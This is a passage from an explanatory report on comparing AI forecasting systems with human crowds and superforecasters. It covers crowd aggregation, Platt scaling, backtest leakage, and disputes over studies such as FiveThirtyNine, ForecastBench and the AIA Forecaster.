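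Sevilla's analysis allows a rough check on how much hindsight helped. The factors in the bottom row of the table, 1.50 and 1.55, are the ones that worked best in hindsight. But Neyman and Roughgarden had derived a factor from theory, about 1.73 for large crowds, and using it with recency weighting also gave a score of 0.111, so hindsight added little in that case. Sevilla got the score down to 0.106 by extremizing away from 36% instead of 50%, because 36% of the questions resolved "yes". Sevilla acknowledges this is cheating in a sense, since nobody could have known the exact rate beforehand, although it seemed fairly stable over time.

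Researchers can avoid the problem by testing a rule on questions they did not use to fit it. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues left out each question in turn, fitted the rule to all the others, and scored it on the one left out. This keeps the answer to the test question out of the fitting, but later events can still improve forecasts of earlier ones. Douven fitted rules for combining AI models to 160 older questions and tested them on the 94 newer ones, which is closer to real use. The best rule scored 0.241, compared with 0.313 for the plain mean of all fifteen models.

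A comparison should treat AI and human forecasts the same way. If a developer uses past questions to recalibrate an AI system's forecasts, for example with Platt scaling, but leaves the human median as it is, part of the AI's advantage may come from the recalibration.

### How many people a crowd needs

The variance identity also shows why the benefit of adding people soon shrinks. Suppose an organiser draws N forecasters at random from a large pool whose forecasts have mean m and variance σ². The expected Brier score of their mean forecast is

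(m − o)² + σ²/N

The first term is the error the pool shares, and adding people from the same pool doesn't reduce it. Averaging reduces the second term, by 90% with ten people and 99% with a hundred. If the pool's forecasts were distributed like the three in the example, the expected score would be 0.084 for one person, 0.065 for the average of ten people, and 0.0625 for the average of an unlimited crowd.

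The 2022 study found a similar pattern when it drew random crowds of 5 to 75 people from the Good Judgment Project. Among untrained people who worked alone, larger crowds did slightly better, mostly because more of the random error cancelled out, but averaging still pulled their forecasts towards 50%. Averaging untrained people's forecasts 30 days before a question resolved improved the expected Brier score by about 0.05 overall. Cancelling random error improved it by 0.07, but greater bias and lost information worsened it by 0.02.

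An analysis of 163 Metaculus questions found that the crowd's Brier score improved from 0.236 with two forecasters to 0.197 with eight and 0.179 with 32. These figures probably exaggerate the effect of crowd size, because the later forecasters had also seen more recent news.

A larger crowd can beat a smaller group of better forecasters. A Metaculus employee analyzed 1,033 yes-or-no questions with at least 50 forecasters each. The employee ranked users by their reputation before each question opened, then took the recency-weighted median of the best 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 who had answered it. The combined forecast of the best five was worse than that of everyone else. The best thirty beat everyone else on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters, but on questions with at least 100, none of the top groups beat the full crowd on average. Removing the lowest-ranked users made the crowd's forecast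 slightly worse.

This seems to contradict Karvetski and colleagues, who improved a crowd by keeping only its most accurate members. But they started with thirty forecasts, all made within two weeks of a question opening. The Metaculus crowds were often much larger and kept updating until the question closed, while a small group's forecasts could become outdated. Metaculus's reputation score rewarded participation as well as accuracy, so it may have been a poor measure of skill. The result is weak evidence about professionals paid to answer every question, because the Metaculus forecasters were volunteers who answered when they liked.

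### One forecaster against a crowd

Suppose an AI system gives the event in the example a probability of 73%, and the event happens. The AI's score of 0.073 is better than the average of the three people's individual scores (0.084) and the score of their median forecast (0.090), but worse than the scores of their mean forecast (0.063) and the mean of their log-odds (0.039). Whether the AI beat the humans therefore depends on how the same three people are scored.

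The median forecast of a crowd is usually more accurate than that of any particular member, which is the basis of a common complaint about comparisons between AI systems and people. When the Forecasting Research Institute announced an update to ForecastBench, a commenter objected that it compared a single AI model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters. The model therefore had to overcome the benefit of aggregation as well as the skill of the people. The commenter thought it fairer to compare one model with one superforecaster, or a crowd of models with a crowd of superforecasters.

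A comparison can also unfairly favor the AI. Comparing the median of ten AI forecasts with one expert's forecast does this, because taking a median reduces random error. The problem can be hard to spot because many AI systems combine several forecasts internally, and a leaderboard may list such a system as a single entry. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes one system that generates several forecasts of an event and has a supervising program reconcile them.

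Ten AI forecasts may contain less independent evidence than ten human ones, so using the same number on each side doesn't necessarily make the comparison fair. Combining ten runs of one model reduces random variation but leaves the errors that come from its training. Different models can share errors too. Peng and colleagues cite research showing that the forecasts of leading models can be highly correlated, and that a weaker model can add more to an ensemble if it makes different mistakes. In their own tests on ForecastBench questions, a pair of weaker models, combined using weights fitted to separate data, matched or beat the strongest single model in 11 of 16 comparison groups. Adding further models did not consistently help.

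The main reply to the complaint is that the right comparison depends on how the forecasts will be used. Running an AI model ten times costs far less than hiring ten good forecasters. An organisation that already employs one analyst may reasonably compare her with the best AI ensemble it can afford, even though only the ensemble benefits from aggregation. An organisation that pays for a panel should compare the ensemble with the panel's combined forecast, because that is what the ensemble would replace.

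Cost is a good reason to use an ensemble, but an ensemble's victory over one person isn't evidence that each of its models is more skilled than that person. In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, the Pros did much better than the bots individually, but the two teams were almost level, so the bots evidently gained more from aggregation. That difference matters to anyone asking whether a single AI forecaster has caught up with a single professional, though it has little bearing on a choice between the two teams.

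## Claims of 2023 and 2024 that models match volunteer crowds

Between October 2023 and September 2024, several research teams compared language models with the volunteer crowds on forecasting platforms. In the earliest study, the model did far worse than the crowd. Later studies reported that an AI system had matched the crowd, come close to it or reached a "superhuman" level. The models they tested are long obsolete, but the same disputes over sample size, timing, recalibration and leaked answers continue.

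### GPT-4 in a 2023 tournament

Schoenegger and Park (2023), in *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, entered GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in a three-month Metaculus tournament that began in July 2023. The tournament had 843 human participants and 51 questions. The researchers used the 23 yes-or-no questions, such as whether India's Chandrayaan-3 mission would land a rover on the moon. GPT-4 answered each question once, in the ordinary chat interface, after reading Metaculus's background text.

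GPT-4 could not update its forecasts, so the researchers compared each one with the crowd's median at the end of the same day. This prevented the humans from benefiting from weeks of later news, but it also made the crowd much smaller than 843 people. On a typical question, 37 people had answered by then.

The crowd was still much more accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.07 against GPT-4's 0.20, and it was closer to the truth on 18 of the 23 questions. The difference was statistically significant even in this small sample (p = 0.003), while GPT-4 did not do significantly better than someone who answered 50% every time. On some questions, the researchers had told GPT-4 the crowd's median, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy.

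This result describes a model from 2023 that could not search for news, three years before a bot led Metaculus's summer cup.

### Twelve models and 31 questions

In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) tested whether models would do better as a group. They asked twelve models 31 yes-or-no questions from another Metaculus tournament, which ran from October 2023 to January 2024. The models ranged from GPT-4 and Claude 2 to much weaker systems, and only three had internet access. They asked each model each question three times, within 48 hours of the question opening, and took the median of all the answers, up to 36 per question.

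The paper compares this median with "a crowd of 925 human forecasters", but 925 is the number of people who made at least one forecast in the tournament. The human forecast was the public median on Metaculus at the end of the day the models answered, or at the end of the second day if they answered on the first. People chose which questions to answer and when, so many of the 925 would not have answered a given question by then. Judging by the 2023 tournament, a typical median may have represented a few dozen people.

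The models scored 0.20 and the crowd 0.19, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.85). In the earlier tournament, GPT-4 had also scored 0.20 but the crowd had scored 0.07, so the main change was in the crowd's score. The new questions were probably harder, which should have worsened the models' score too, so the models may have improved somewhat even though their score didn't change. GPT-4's own median forecast scored 0.15 this time, better than both the twelve-model median and the crowd, though neither difference was significant.

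That alone doesn't establish equality, so the researchers added an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any difference larger than a chosen margin. They set the margin at a conventional "medium" effect of half a standard deviation, or 0.081 on the Brier scale, and the data ruled out a larger difference. However, they had not preregistered the test, and they acknowledged that the margin was quite wide.

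The equivalence margin of 0.081 was wide enough to cover most differences that matter in forecasting. FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* points out that the human crowd's Brier score of 0.19 is within that margin of the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Perfect foresight is also within the margin of a forecaster who gives 72% to every event that happens and 28% to every event that doesn't. FutureSearch sells AI forecasting and disclosed that its business would suffer if simple systems could forecast well enough. Its first example slightly overstates the test's weakness, because the test requires the whole range of plausible differences to fit inside the margin, not just the observed one. With only 31 questions, the always-50% forecaster would have failed. But with enough questions, a forecaster whose true score was 0.06 worse than the crowd's would have been judged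 equivalent to it.

The published test statistics imply a standard error of about 0.04 for the difference between the models and the crowd. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from the models being 0.07 better to their being 0.09 worse. A rough formula gives the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *d*:

n ≈ (2.8 × s / d)²

Here *s* is the combined standard deviation of the two sets of scores, about 0.225 in this study. Detecting a difference of 0.03 would take about 440 questions. With 31 questions, the chance of detecting it is about 11%.

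The researchers' test treated the two sets of scores as independent, even though both groups had answered the same 31 questions. A paired test, which compares scores question by question, would usually remove some of the variation caused by hard and easy questions, but 31 questions would still be a small sample.

The models also leaned towards "yes", with an average forecast of 57% when only 14 of the 31 events (45%) happened. In a second experiment, the researchers showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the human median and let them revise their forecasts. GPT-4's score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. A plain average of the model's first forecast and the human median did better still, scoring 0.13 for GPT-4 and 0.14 for Claude 2. The score of a model that has seen the crowd's forecast therefore partly reflects the crowd's skill, and is poor evidence of how well the model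 forecasts alone.

Later tests used more questions. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* used 464 Metaculus questions and found that the best models of 2025 seemed to outperform the human crowd but did worse than the experts.

### Matching a crowd in time

In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), Halawi, Zhang and colleagues built a more capable system and tested it on 914 yes-or-no questions. The system searched for news, discarded irrelevant articles, summarized the rest and asked two versions of GPT-4 for three forecasts each. One version had extra training on successful forecasts of older questions. The system combined the six forecasts with a trimmed mean, which reduces the influence of extreme values.

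This was a backtest, meaning that the answers were already known when the system made its forecasts. All the questions had opened after 1 June 2023, when the models' training data had ended, and the system was supposed to read only news from before a simulated forecast date. The researchers chose up to five dates for each question, close together at first and then further apart:

Days after opening = (days from opening to closing − 1)^(k/5), for k = 1 to 5

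For a question scheduled to stay open for 70 days, this gives roughly days 2, 5, 13, 30 and 69. On each date, the researchers compared the system's forecast with the platform's combined human forecast. They averaged each question's scores over the dates, then averaged the results over all the questions. Both the humans and the system could therefore update as news arrived.

The researchers dropped any forecast dates after a question had resolved, but they didn't use the resolution date to space the others. A question such as "Will the rocket launch by 30 April?" resolves early only if the launch happens, so spacing the forecasts between the opening and resolution dates would have revealed information about the answer.

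FutureSearch criticizes *Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting*, a 2024 paper, for comparing 15 April prices on the prediction market Manifold with AI forecasts made on an unspecified later date. The paper's AI system might have had access to news that the traders had not seen.

Over all 914 questions, Halawi and colleagues' system scored 0.179 and the crowd 0.149, which the paper describes as nearing human performance. FutureSearch considered the paper by far the best of those it reviewed, but objected that Halawi and colleagues had elsewhere called a difference of 0.02 a large margin. The system did improve on earlier AI forecasts. The best model without news retrieval had scored 0.208, and the system closed only about half of that model's gap to the crowd.

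Combining the system's forecasts with the crowd's also improved accuracy slightly. A weighted average that gave the crowd four times as much weight as the system scored 0.146, compared with 0.149 for the crowd alone. A system can therefore be less accurate than a crowd and still add information the crowd missed.

### Letting the system choose its questions

The paper's claim to have surpassed the crowd "in some settings" depends on letting the system choose when to forecast. The researchers studied a separate set of older questions to find where the system did best relative to humans, and then applied three conditions to the test questions:

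- the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%;
- the forecast date was one of the first three;
- the system had found at least five relevant articles.

When all three conditions held, the system scored 0.240 and the crowd 0.247. These cases covered 22% of the forecasts and 43% of the questions. Choosing the conditions on separate data was good practice because it prevented the researchers from picking test questions that happened to favor the system. They called the system's lead significant because it exceeded 1.5 standard errors, a lower threshold than the usual two or so.

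The first condition removes the forecasts on which a good crowd can most outperform chance. For a well-calibrated crowd, the p(1 − p) term alone is between 0.21 and 0.25 in that range, so even an excellent crowd can't score much better than a constant forecast of 50%. This crowd scored 0.247, only slightly better than the 0.25 that a constant 50% forecast would score.

The crowd's advantage came from forecasts where its prediction was below 30% or above 70%. When the crowd was between 30% and 70%, whatever the date or number of articles, the system scored 0.238 and the crowd 0.240. These cases made up 51% of forecasts. If they also had 51% of the weight in the overall averages, the averages for the remaining forecasts would be about 0.12 for the system and 0.05 for the crowd. These are rough estimates because the paper first averaged scores within each question. The researchers noticed that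 their system rarely gave very low probabilities, and suggested that safety training had made the models hedge.

Halawi and colleagues defended the selection by arguing that people on forecasting platforms also choose their questions. That is reasonable when comparing the system with an individual user, who may answer only questions about subjects she knows. But the crowd's combined forecast covers every question, and an organisation that needs all of them answered can't use a system that skips the ones that are hard for it. The first condition also requires the crowd's forecast before the system can answer, so the system could supplement an existing crowd but not replace one.

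Nobody can fairly repeat this test with current models, because their training data may include the answers. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) introduced ForecastBench, which avoids the problem by using questions about events that have not happened yet.

### FiveThirtyNine and Platt scaling

The boldest claim came from the Center for AI Safety, an American research nonprofit. In September 2024, Phan, Zeng and colleagues announced a bot called FiveThirtyNine in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*. The bot used OpenAI's GPT-4o to search for news, list arguments on each side and estimate a probability. They wrote that it beat experienced human forecasters and performed about as well as crowds of them, and reasoned that "since crowds are for the most part superhuman, so is FiveThirtyNine".

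This definition of superhuman has some merit. Metaculus's combined forecast outperforms nearly all of the site's users, so a bot that matched it would also outperform them. One reader of FutureSearch's critique thought that requiring an AI to beat the crowd was an unfairly high standard. FutureSearch replied that a few enthusiastic individuals perform at roughly the crowd's level, and that rivaling the crowd was the papers' own claim.

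The evidence was a backtest on 177 events from Metaculus. FiveThirtyNine's accuracy was 87.7% and the crowd's 87.0%. If accuracy here means the share of forecasts on the correct side of 50%, the difference is about one question. That measure also treats 51% and 99% as equally good forecasts of an event that happens. The team's technical report gave Brier scores as well:

| | Brier score |
|---|---|
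| FiveThirtyNine, original forecasts | 0.0999 |
| Metaculus crowd | 0.0952 |
| FiveThirtyNine, after Platt scaling | 0.0934 |

The bot beat the crowd only after Platt scaling, a method of recalibration that adjusts a system's probabilities using its past results. It takes the log-odds of the original forecast f, multiplies them by one number, adds another and converts the answer back into a probability:

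Adjusted forecast = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a × ln(f / (1 − f)) + b)))

The developer chooses the values of a and b that work best on questions with known answers. If b is zero, this is the formula for extremizing. A negative b moves every forecast towards "no", which helps a model whose forecasts lean too far towards "yes". With a = 1.5 and b = −0.3, for example, a forecast of 80% becomes 86% and one of 20% becomes 8%.

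Platt scaling improved the bot's score by 0.0065, turning a deficit of 0.0047 into a lead of 0.0018. The crowd's forecasts received no such adjustment, and FutureSearch asked whether the bot would still have won if they had. A 2% improvement in the crowd's score would have restored its lead. This seems achievable, since extremizing improved Sevilla's best combination of Metaculus forecasts by about 4%. Sevilla used different questions and a different way of combining forecasts, so this result doesn't prove that the crowd would have won, but it shows that adjusting human forecasts can easily improve their score by more than the bot's lead.

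The lead was also too small to mean much. A reader of the team's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, titled *AI forecasting bots incoming*, complained that it had no significance tests. Even if the difference between the two sides' scores had a standard deviation of only 0.05 across questions, the standard error over 177 questions would have been 0.0038, twice the lead.

Another reader wondered whether the human score came from a crowd. The technical report mentioned sampling five forecasts for each question and averaging the results, which could have meant scoring five people separately. That would have measured typical users without the benefit of combining their forecasts. FutureSearch first made the same criticism, then withdrew it after a commenter explained that the five forecasts probably came from the bot.

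### The failed replication and leakage

Danny Halawi, who led the earlier retrieval study, ran FiveThirtyNine's code on 324 other questions, all opened after November 2023. He reported the results in the comments on *AI forecasting bots incoming* at LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141. That gap of 0.054 is almost as large as the bot's advantage over always answering 50%. One commenter wanted someone else to check the replication before trusting it, which was sensible because Halawi's result differed so much from the original.

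Halawi also questioned whether the original test was fair. The team assumed that GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, but the model could report that Mike Johnson had replaced Kevin McCarthy as speaker of the US House of Representatives, which happened at the end of that month. One of the Metaculus questions was about that change, so GPT-4o's answer to it could have come from its training data.

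This is leakage, in which information from after the supposed forecast date reaches the system. It favors the AI in a backtest because the humans made their forecasts before anyone knew the answer. Leakage can also come through a search engine. FiveThirtyNine relied on date filters to exclude later articles, but websites often update an article without changing its original date. One LessWrong commenter searched for "Israel attack on Iran", limiting the results to before October 2023. The first result was dated August 2022 but contained updates from April 2024, and one test question was whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024.

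Even an unedited archive of old articles can leak information through search rankings. If an event happens, people may link to the articles that predicted it, and a search engine may then rank those articles first. A bot that reads the top results will find more arguments for the correct answer than someone searching before the event would have. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe many forms of leakage and warn that they make it hard to trust claims of human-level forecasting.

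It is unclear how much leakage helped FiveThirtyNine. The commenter who found the updated article later rechecked the code and acknowledged that it looked for the date of an article's last update, though he doubted those dates were reliable. Halawi used the same retrieval code, so search leaks could have helped the bot in his test too, but it still lost badly. The difference between the two results may therefore have more to do with the model's training data or the choice of questions.

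One of the report's authors replied that the team had screened out leaked information more carefully than critics assumed. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, defended the word "superhuman". The announcement defined the word as roughly crowd-level accuracy, not superiority in every respect, and listed weaknesses such as poor forecasts of very recent events. The centre's site calls FiveThirtyNine superhuman, but the version on LessWrong calls it just "an AI forecasting bot".

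Metaculus offered to pay the bot's running costs if the team entered it in a live tournament, where leakage is impossible because nobody knows the answers yet. Metaculus runs those tournaments, so it had an interest in the dispute. Its *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking* maintained that AI could not yet match experienced forecasters. FutureSearch was slightly more favorable, writing in September 2024 that AI systems could be better than average forecasters, or even experienced ones, but were very unlikely to be close to the crowd or the top 2% of Metaculus users.

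AI systems have since come much closer to Metaculus's professional forecasters in live tournaments. But researchers still use backtests to support claims of parity. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses them to support a claim of parity with superforecasters.

### Who was in the crowd

All four teams compared AI with combined forecasts from people who had chosen to take part, but the crowds differed.

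| | Human crowd | Time of the human forecast | Crowd's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoenegger and Park | Median of Metaculus users, typically 37 per question | Same day as GPT-4's forecast | 0.07 |
| Schoenegger and colleagues | Median of whichever of the 925 Metaculus entrants had answered | Within a few days of the question opening | 0.19 |
| Halawi and colleagues | Combined forecasts or prices from five platforms | Up to five dates per question | 0.149 |
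| Phan and colleagues | Combined forecast of Metaculus users | A past date, with the bot's news limited to match | 0.095 |

Three of these crowds came entirely from Metaculus, yet their scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.19. Some of the variation may come from who answered and when, but the questions also differed, so these scores don't rank the crowds by skill.

Halawi and colleagues compared their system mostly with prediction markets rather than tournament crowds. Of their 914 questions, 597 came from Polymarket and Manifold, where the human forecast was a price set by traders. Douven argues that an active market is harder to match than a panel of people answering separately, because traders respond to news and to one another. The system trailed the crowd by 0.045 on Polymarket, where people bet real money, 0.030 on Metaculus, and 0.019 on Manifold, where people mostly bet play money.

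## ForecastBench's two human panels of 2024

In July 2024, Karger, Bastani and colleagues gave the same 200 unresolved questions to language models, members of the public and superforecasters. *ForecastBench* (2025) found that the best model was about as accurate as the public panel and clearly less accurate than the superforecasters.

### The questions and freeze values

Ninety of the 200 questions were market questions, taken from Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket and RAND's forecasting site. One asked whether the Cavendish banana would fall below half of world banana exports in any year before 2035. The other 110 were dataset questions, which a program generated from regularly updated sources such as share prices, conflict records and chess ratings. One asked whether the weather station at Abbeville, France, would record a higher average temperature on a later date than on 21 July 2024,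 the day the forecasts were due.

Each market question needed one forecast, and each dataset question needed eight, for dates between one week and ten years ahead. The published results cover dates up to 180 days ahead, which gives 422 dataset forecasts and 76 market forecasts.

Most questions came with a freeze value, recorded about ten days before the deadline. For a market question, this was the platform's current price or combined forecast, which was 48% for the banana question. For a dataset question, it was the latest figure, such as 17.95°C at Abbeville. The researchers ran each model with and without the market freeze values. The human forecasters had these values too, so it is fairer to compare them with the models that also had them. *The Copier Line* found a freeze value on all 90 market questions in the human set, and one superforecaster wrote that "the current market price of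 36% is about right".

Karger and colleagues averaged the Brier scores on dataset questions and market questions separately, then took the mean of the two averages as the overall score. Many market questions had not yet resolved, so they scored those by the squared distance between a forecast and the platform's latest forecast. Someone who forecast 40% when the platform's forecast was 45% would score 0.0025, however uncertain the event was. This rule produces low scores and rewards forecasters for staying close to the crowd's forecast.

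### How the two panels worked

The researchers recruited the public panel through Facebook advertisements and Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in online studies. Recruits first took a short survey, and the researchers removed some for suspicious behaviour, such as answering very fast. The rest answered 20 randomly chosen questions and explained their forecasts.

Each superforecaster also received 20 random questions. About halfway through the study, the researchers moved them into a group stage, where they could read and discuss one another's forecasts and reasons, revise their own answers, and answer questions beyond their original 20.

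| | Public panel | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People | 500 | 39 |
| Time | One hour | Nine days |
| Pay | $5 plus an accuracy bonus for the first survey, $10 for the main one | $1,000 plus an accuracy bonus |
| Answers per question | 49 on average, at least 40 | 8 on average, at least 3 |
| Discussion | None | In the second half |

For each question, the researchers took the median forecast of each panel and scored that.

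### One model, two verdicts

The best model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released the month before.

| | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecaster median | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public median | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with market freeze values | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without them | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |

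With the prices, Claude was 0.001 behind the public and 0.026 behind the superforecasters. The second difference was highly significant (p < 0.001). With the same Claude forecasts, the researchers could have announced that AI forecasts about as well as people if they had recruited only the public, but would have reported a clear human win if they had recruited only superforecasters.

Claude appears tied with the public overall because its 0.015 advantage on dataset questions nearly cancels out its 0.018 disadvantage on market questions. The overall score gives the 76 market forecasts as much total weight as the 422 dataset forecasts. If every forecast counted equally, Claude would score about 0.133, ahead of the public at 0.143 but still behind the superforecasters at 0.111.

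The market scores also changed as more questions resolved. The 2024 version of Karger, Bastani and colleagues' *ForecastBench* covered dataset forecasts only up to 30 days ahead. It gave overall scores of 0.093 for the superforecasters, 0.107 for the public and 0.111 for Claude. On market questions, the public was slightly ahead of the superforecasters, at 0.048 against 0.051. The rule for unresolved questions lowered scores on the market questions, so always answering 50% would have scored 0.165 instead of the usual 0.25. In the 2025 version, the superforecasters led the public on market questions by 0.015. By August 2026, 57 of the market questions had resolved, and the superforecasters' score on those was 0.083.

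The significance tests treat the questions as independent, although a fall in the stock market could settle many share-price questions at once. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this may overstate their confidence, but think the variety of topics makes a different conclusion unlikely. The superforecasters did not lead at every time range. Claude did better on 90-day forecasts, scoring 0.151 to their 0.172 (lower is better).

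### Combination questions that no person answered

The models also answered combination questions, which pair two ordinary questions and ask for the probability of each possible result: both events, only the first, only the second, or neither. The researchers did not give these to the panels because superforecasters' time is expensive. They estimated the human answers by assuming that the two events were independent:

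P(both) = P(first) × P(second)

Suppose a panel's median forecast was 60% for a record high in the US stock market and 30% for a US recession. The formula gives an 18% chance of both. Anyone who thought about both events together would probably give a lower number, because a recession makes a record high less likely.

On a set that included combination questions, the superforecasters scored 0.076, the public 0.096 and the best model, now GPT-4o, 0.130. The public's lead over the best model had grown from 0.001 to 0.034. The human scores improved partly because combination questions produce lower scores. Someone who gives each of two events a 50% chance gives 25% to each of the four possible outcomes, and scores 0.1875 instead of 0.25. The models had the same advantage, so their poor results indicate real weakness.

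Karger and colleagues argue that the formula underestimates the humans, who could have allowed for links between the events. That is probably true of careful forecasters, but the formula also helps the humans by making their four probabilities add up to 100%. People who had to fill in all four themselves, for eight dates, might have made mistakes. The models had also forecast the two events separately, so the researchers could have multiplied those forecasts in the same way to see how much of the gap came from the models' handling of combinations.

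### What a paid hour measures

Members of the public panel had an average of 11 dataset questions and nine market questions each. Each dataset question required forecasts for eight dates, so a member had to make about 97 forecasts in an hour, or one every 37 seconds, including the time to read the questions and write down reasons. The accuracy bonus applied only to the first survey, and the main survey paid a flat $10. The panel's score therefore measures quick guesses by people with little financial reason to research their answers, not how well they could forecast if they tried hard.

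The panel was also not a representative sample of any country's public. About 31% of its members lived in South Africa, 15% in the United States and 9% in Poland, and three quarters were under 35. Many questions were about American shares and economic statistics. Older Americans might have known more about these subjects, though it is hard to tell how much that would have helped them predict whether a share price would rise.

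Alur and colleagues later rescored both panels, counting all forecasts equally. Using the median forecast instead of the mean improved the public's score considerably, from 0.159 to 0.145, probably because some members of the public gave extreme answers. The superforecasters' median and mean scored almost the same, at 0.111 and 0.112.

These figures also allow a rough comparison between a model and a typical member of the panel, which the original study did not make. The mean forecast can't score worse than the average of the individual scores, so the average member must have scored 0.159 or worse. Claude scored about 0.133 on the same basis. The best model of mid-2024 was therefore more accurate than the average person on this panel, even though the official result put it level with the panel's median forecast.

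The two panels differed in pay, time and discussion as well as talent, so the gap of 0.025 between them doesn't measure how much better superforecasters are at forecasting. The panel of ordinary people would presumably have done better with nine days, a group stage and $1,000 each.

### Whether eight superforecasters make a crowd

The 39 superforecasters were assigned 780 answers in total, or about four per question. Questions received eight answers on average, so roughly half of all answers were to questions the superforecasters had chosen themselves. Letting them choose probably helped the panel, since people tend to choose subjects they know, but it also left some questions with only three answers.

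Averaging three forecasts removes 67% of the variance from independent random errors, averaging eight removes 88%, and averaging 16 removes 94%. Eight forecasts therefore give most of the benefit, but the average of only three still depends heavily on who answered the question. The superforecasters' errors were also not fully independent by the end, because they had read one another's forecasts.

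Good Judgment, which was not involved in the study, says that even its smallest client projects usually have at least 16 superforecasters per question, along with structured ways to combine and challenge their forecasts. It sells those projects, so it has a commercial interest in the argument. By the calculation above, averaging 16 forecasts instead of eight would bring only a small gain, so most of any improvement would have to come from better teamwork or from updating.

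Good Judgment complained in an April 2026 essay that the superforecasters "did not work in teams", and in a July essay it objected to their "minimal updating". The first claim is at least partly wrong, because the superforecasters could discuss every question during the group stage, which lasted about half of the study. But they had only a few days for 200 questions, while the elite teams in the Good Judgment Project had a whole season to learn to work together. The paper gives one score for the panel, so it does not show how much the discussion improved the forecasts.

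Neither the human forecasters nor the models could update their forecasts. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also prevents the superforecasters from using one of their main strengths.

The panel was probably weaker than the best team Good Judgment could have assembled. This does not undermine the 2024 result, because a model that loses to a weaker panel would presumably lose to a stronger one. It matters more when an AI system matches the panel, as the Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2026, still using the 2024 panel. The institute announced a new superforecaster round for that autumn.

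### The public panel falls to 22nd

On the original leaderboard, the public median ranked second, behind the superforecasters. By October 2025 it had fallen to 22nd, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger in *How well can large language models predict the future?*. The leading model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 and the superforecasters scored 0.081. These scores are adjusted for question difficulty because GPT-4.5 answered none of the July 2024 questions.

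The public's forecasts had not changed since July 2024, so the public fell in the ranking because models improved. Its exact rank is less informative than it seems, because ForecastBench has entered the same model several times with different instructions. In the 2024 results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet took four of the top ten places.

Bastani and colleagues concluded that models now forecast better than the general public. The models had beaten the median forecast of about 49 people, which is harder than beating a typical member of the group, but those people had spent only about half a minute on each forecast. The result is good evidence that models had become more accurate than this kind of paid panel answering quickly, but weaker evidence that they forecast better than members of the public who are willing to do research.

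Part of GPT-4.5's score also came from other people's forecasts. On market questions, its answers correlated at 0.994 with the freeze values. It matched the freeze value exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and half of its answers were within 0.5 percentage points of it. The public panel had also seen prices, so this was not an unfair advantage, but a model that copies a price shows little forecasting skill of its own.

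### The AIA Forecaster's backtest

Because the superforecasters' answers are public, other teams can test new systems against them without hiring forecasters. Alur and colleagues at the hedge fund Bridgewater did this in 2025 with a system called the AIA Forecaster. Ten copies of OpenAI's o3 model each search for news and make a forecast. A supervising program looks for disagreements, runs further searches to settle them and produces a combined forecast, which the system adjusts with Platt scaling.

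On the 498 forecasts from July 2024, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.1076 and the superforecaster median scored 0.1110. The difference was not significant (p = 0.15). The superforecasters' score is higher than the 0.096 in the original study because Alur and colleagues counted every forecast equally. With the original weighting, the scores would be about 0.094 and 0.096, and the system's lead would shrink from 0.0034 to 0.0015. On market questions alone, the superforecasters were slightly ahead, at 0.0740 against 0.0753.

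The paper reports a second comparison, on data from August 2025, in which the system scored 0.1099 and the superforecasters 0.1152 (p = 0.09). This comparison is probably not independent of the first. The superforecasters had forecast only once, in July 2024, and the newer data contained 104 more forecasts, or about one for each dataset question. These are most likely the one-year-ahead forecasts, which came due in July 2025. The second comparison's 602 forecasts would then include all 498 from the first.

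Before Platt scaling, the system scored 0.1125, slightly worse than the superforecasters. FiveThirtyNine had also needed Platt scaling to pass its human crowd, but it was not compared with human forecasts adjusted in the same way. Alur and colleagues applied the same kind of adjustment to the superforecasters' median at many strengths, and the AIA Forecaster stayed ahead even at the strength that worked best for the humans. They had taken their own system's setting from Neyman and Roughgarden's theory instead of fitting it to the questions. Combining ten AI forecasts was also reasonably fair, since the human median combined about eight.

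Leakage is harder to rule out because, although the model's training data ended before July 2024, the system searched the web in 2025, when the answers were available. One search limited to July 2024 returned a company's share price from July 2025 because the web page displayed live prices. Another, about a chess player's rating, found a Wikipedia article that mentioned his later results.

The team used a language model to flag search results that leaked later information, then checked 502 results by hand. The model had correctly flagged 16 leaks, missed nine and raised 65 false alarms. From this, the team estimated that about 1.65% of all search results contained a leak.

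The share of questions affected can be higher than that, because each forecast draws on many results. If a question used 20 results and leaks were independent, the chance of at least one leak would be 28%. In the paper's example from another set of questions, 17% of a different model's searches had leaks, which affected 57% of the questions.

Alur and colleagues tested the effect of the leaks by removing every flagged result, which changed the score of a simpler version of the system from 0.1159 to 0.1161. They then replaced the forecast with 50% on any question with at least five flags, and the score rose to 0.1166. Both changes are much smaller than the lead of 0.0034. But the checker missed nine of the 25 leaks in the hand-checked sample, and neither test can correct for unflagged leaks. If unflagged leaks turned seven of the 498 forecasts from 50% into near-certain correct answers, the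 score would improve by about 0.0035, slightly more than the whole lead.

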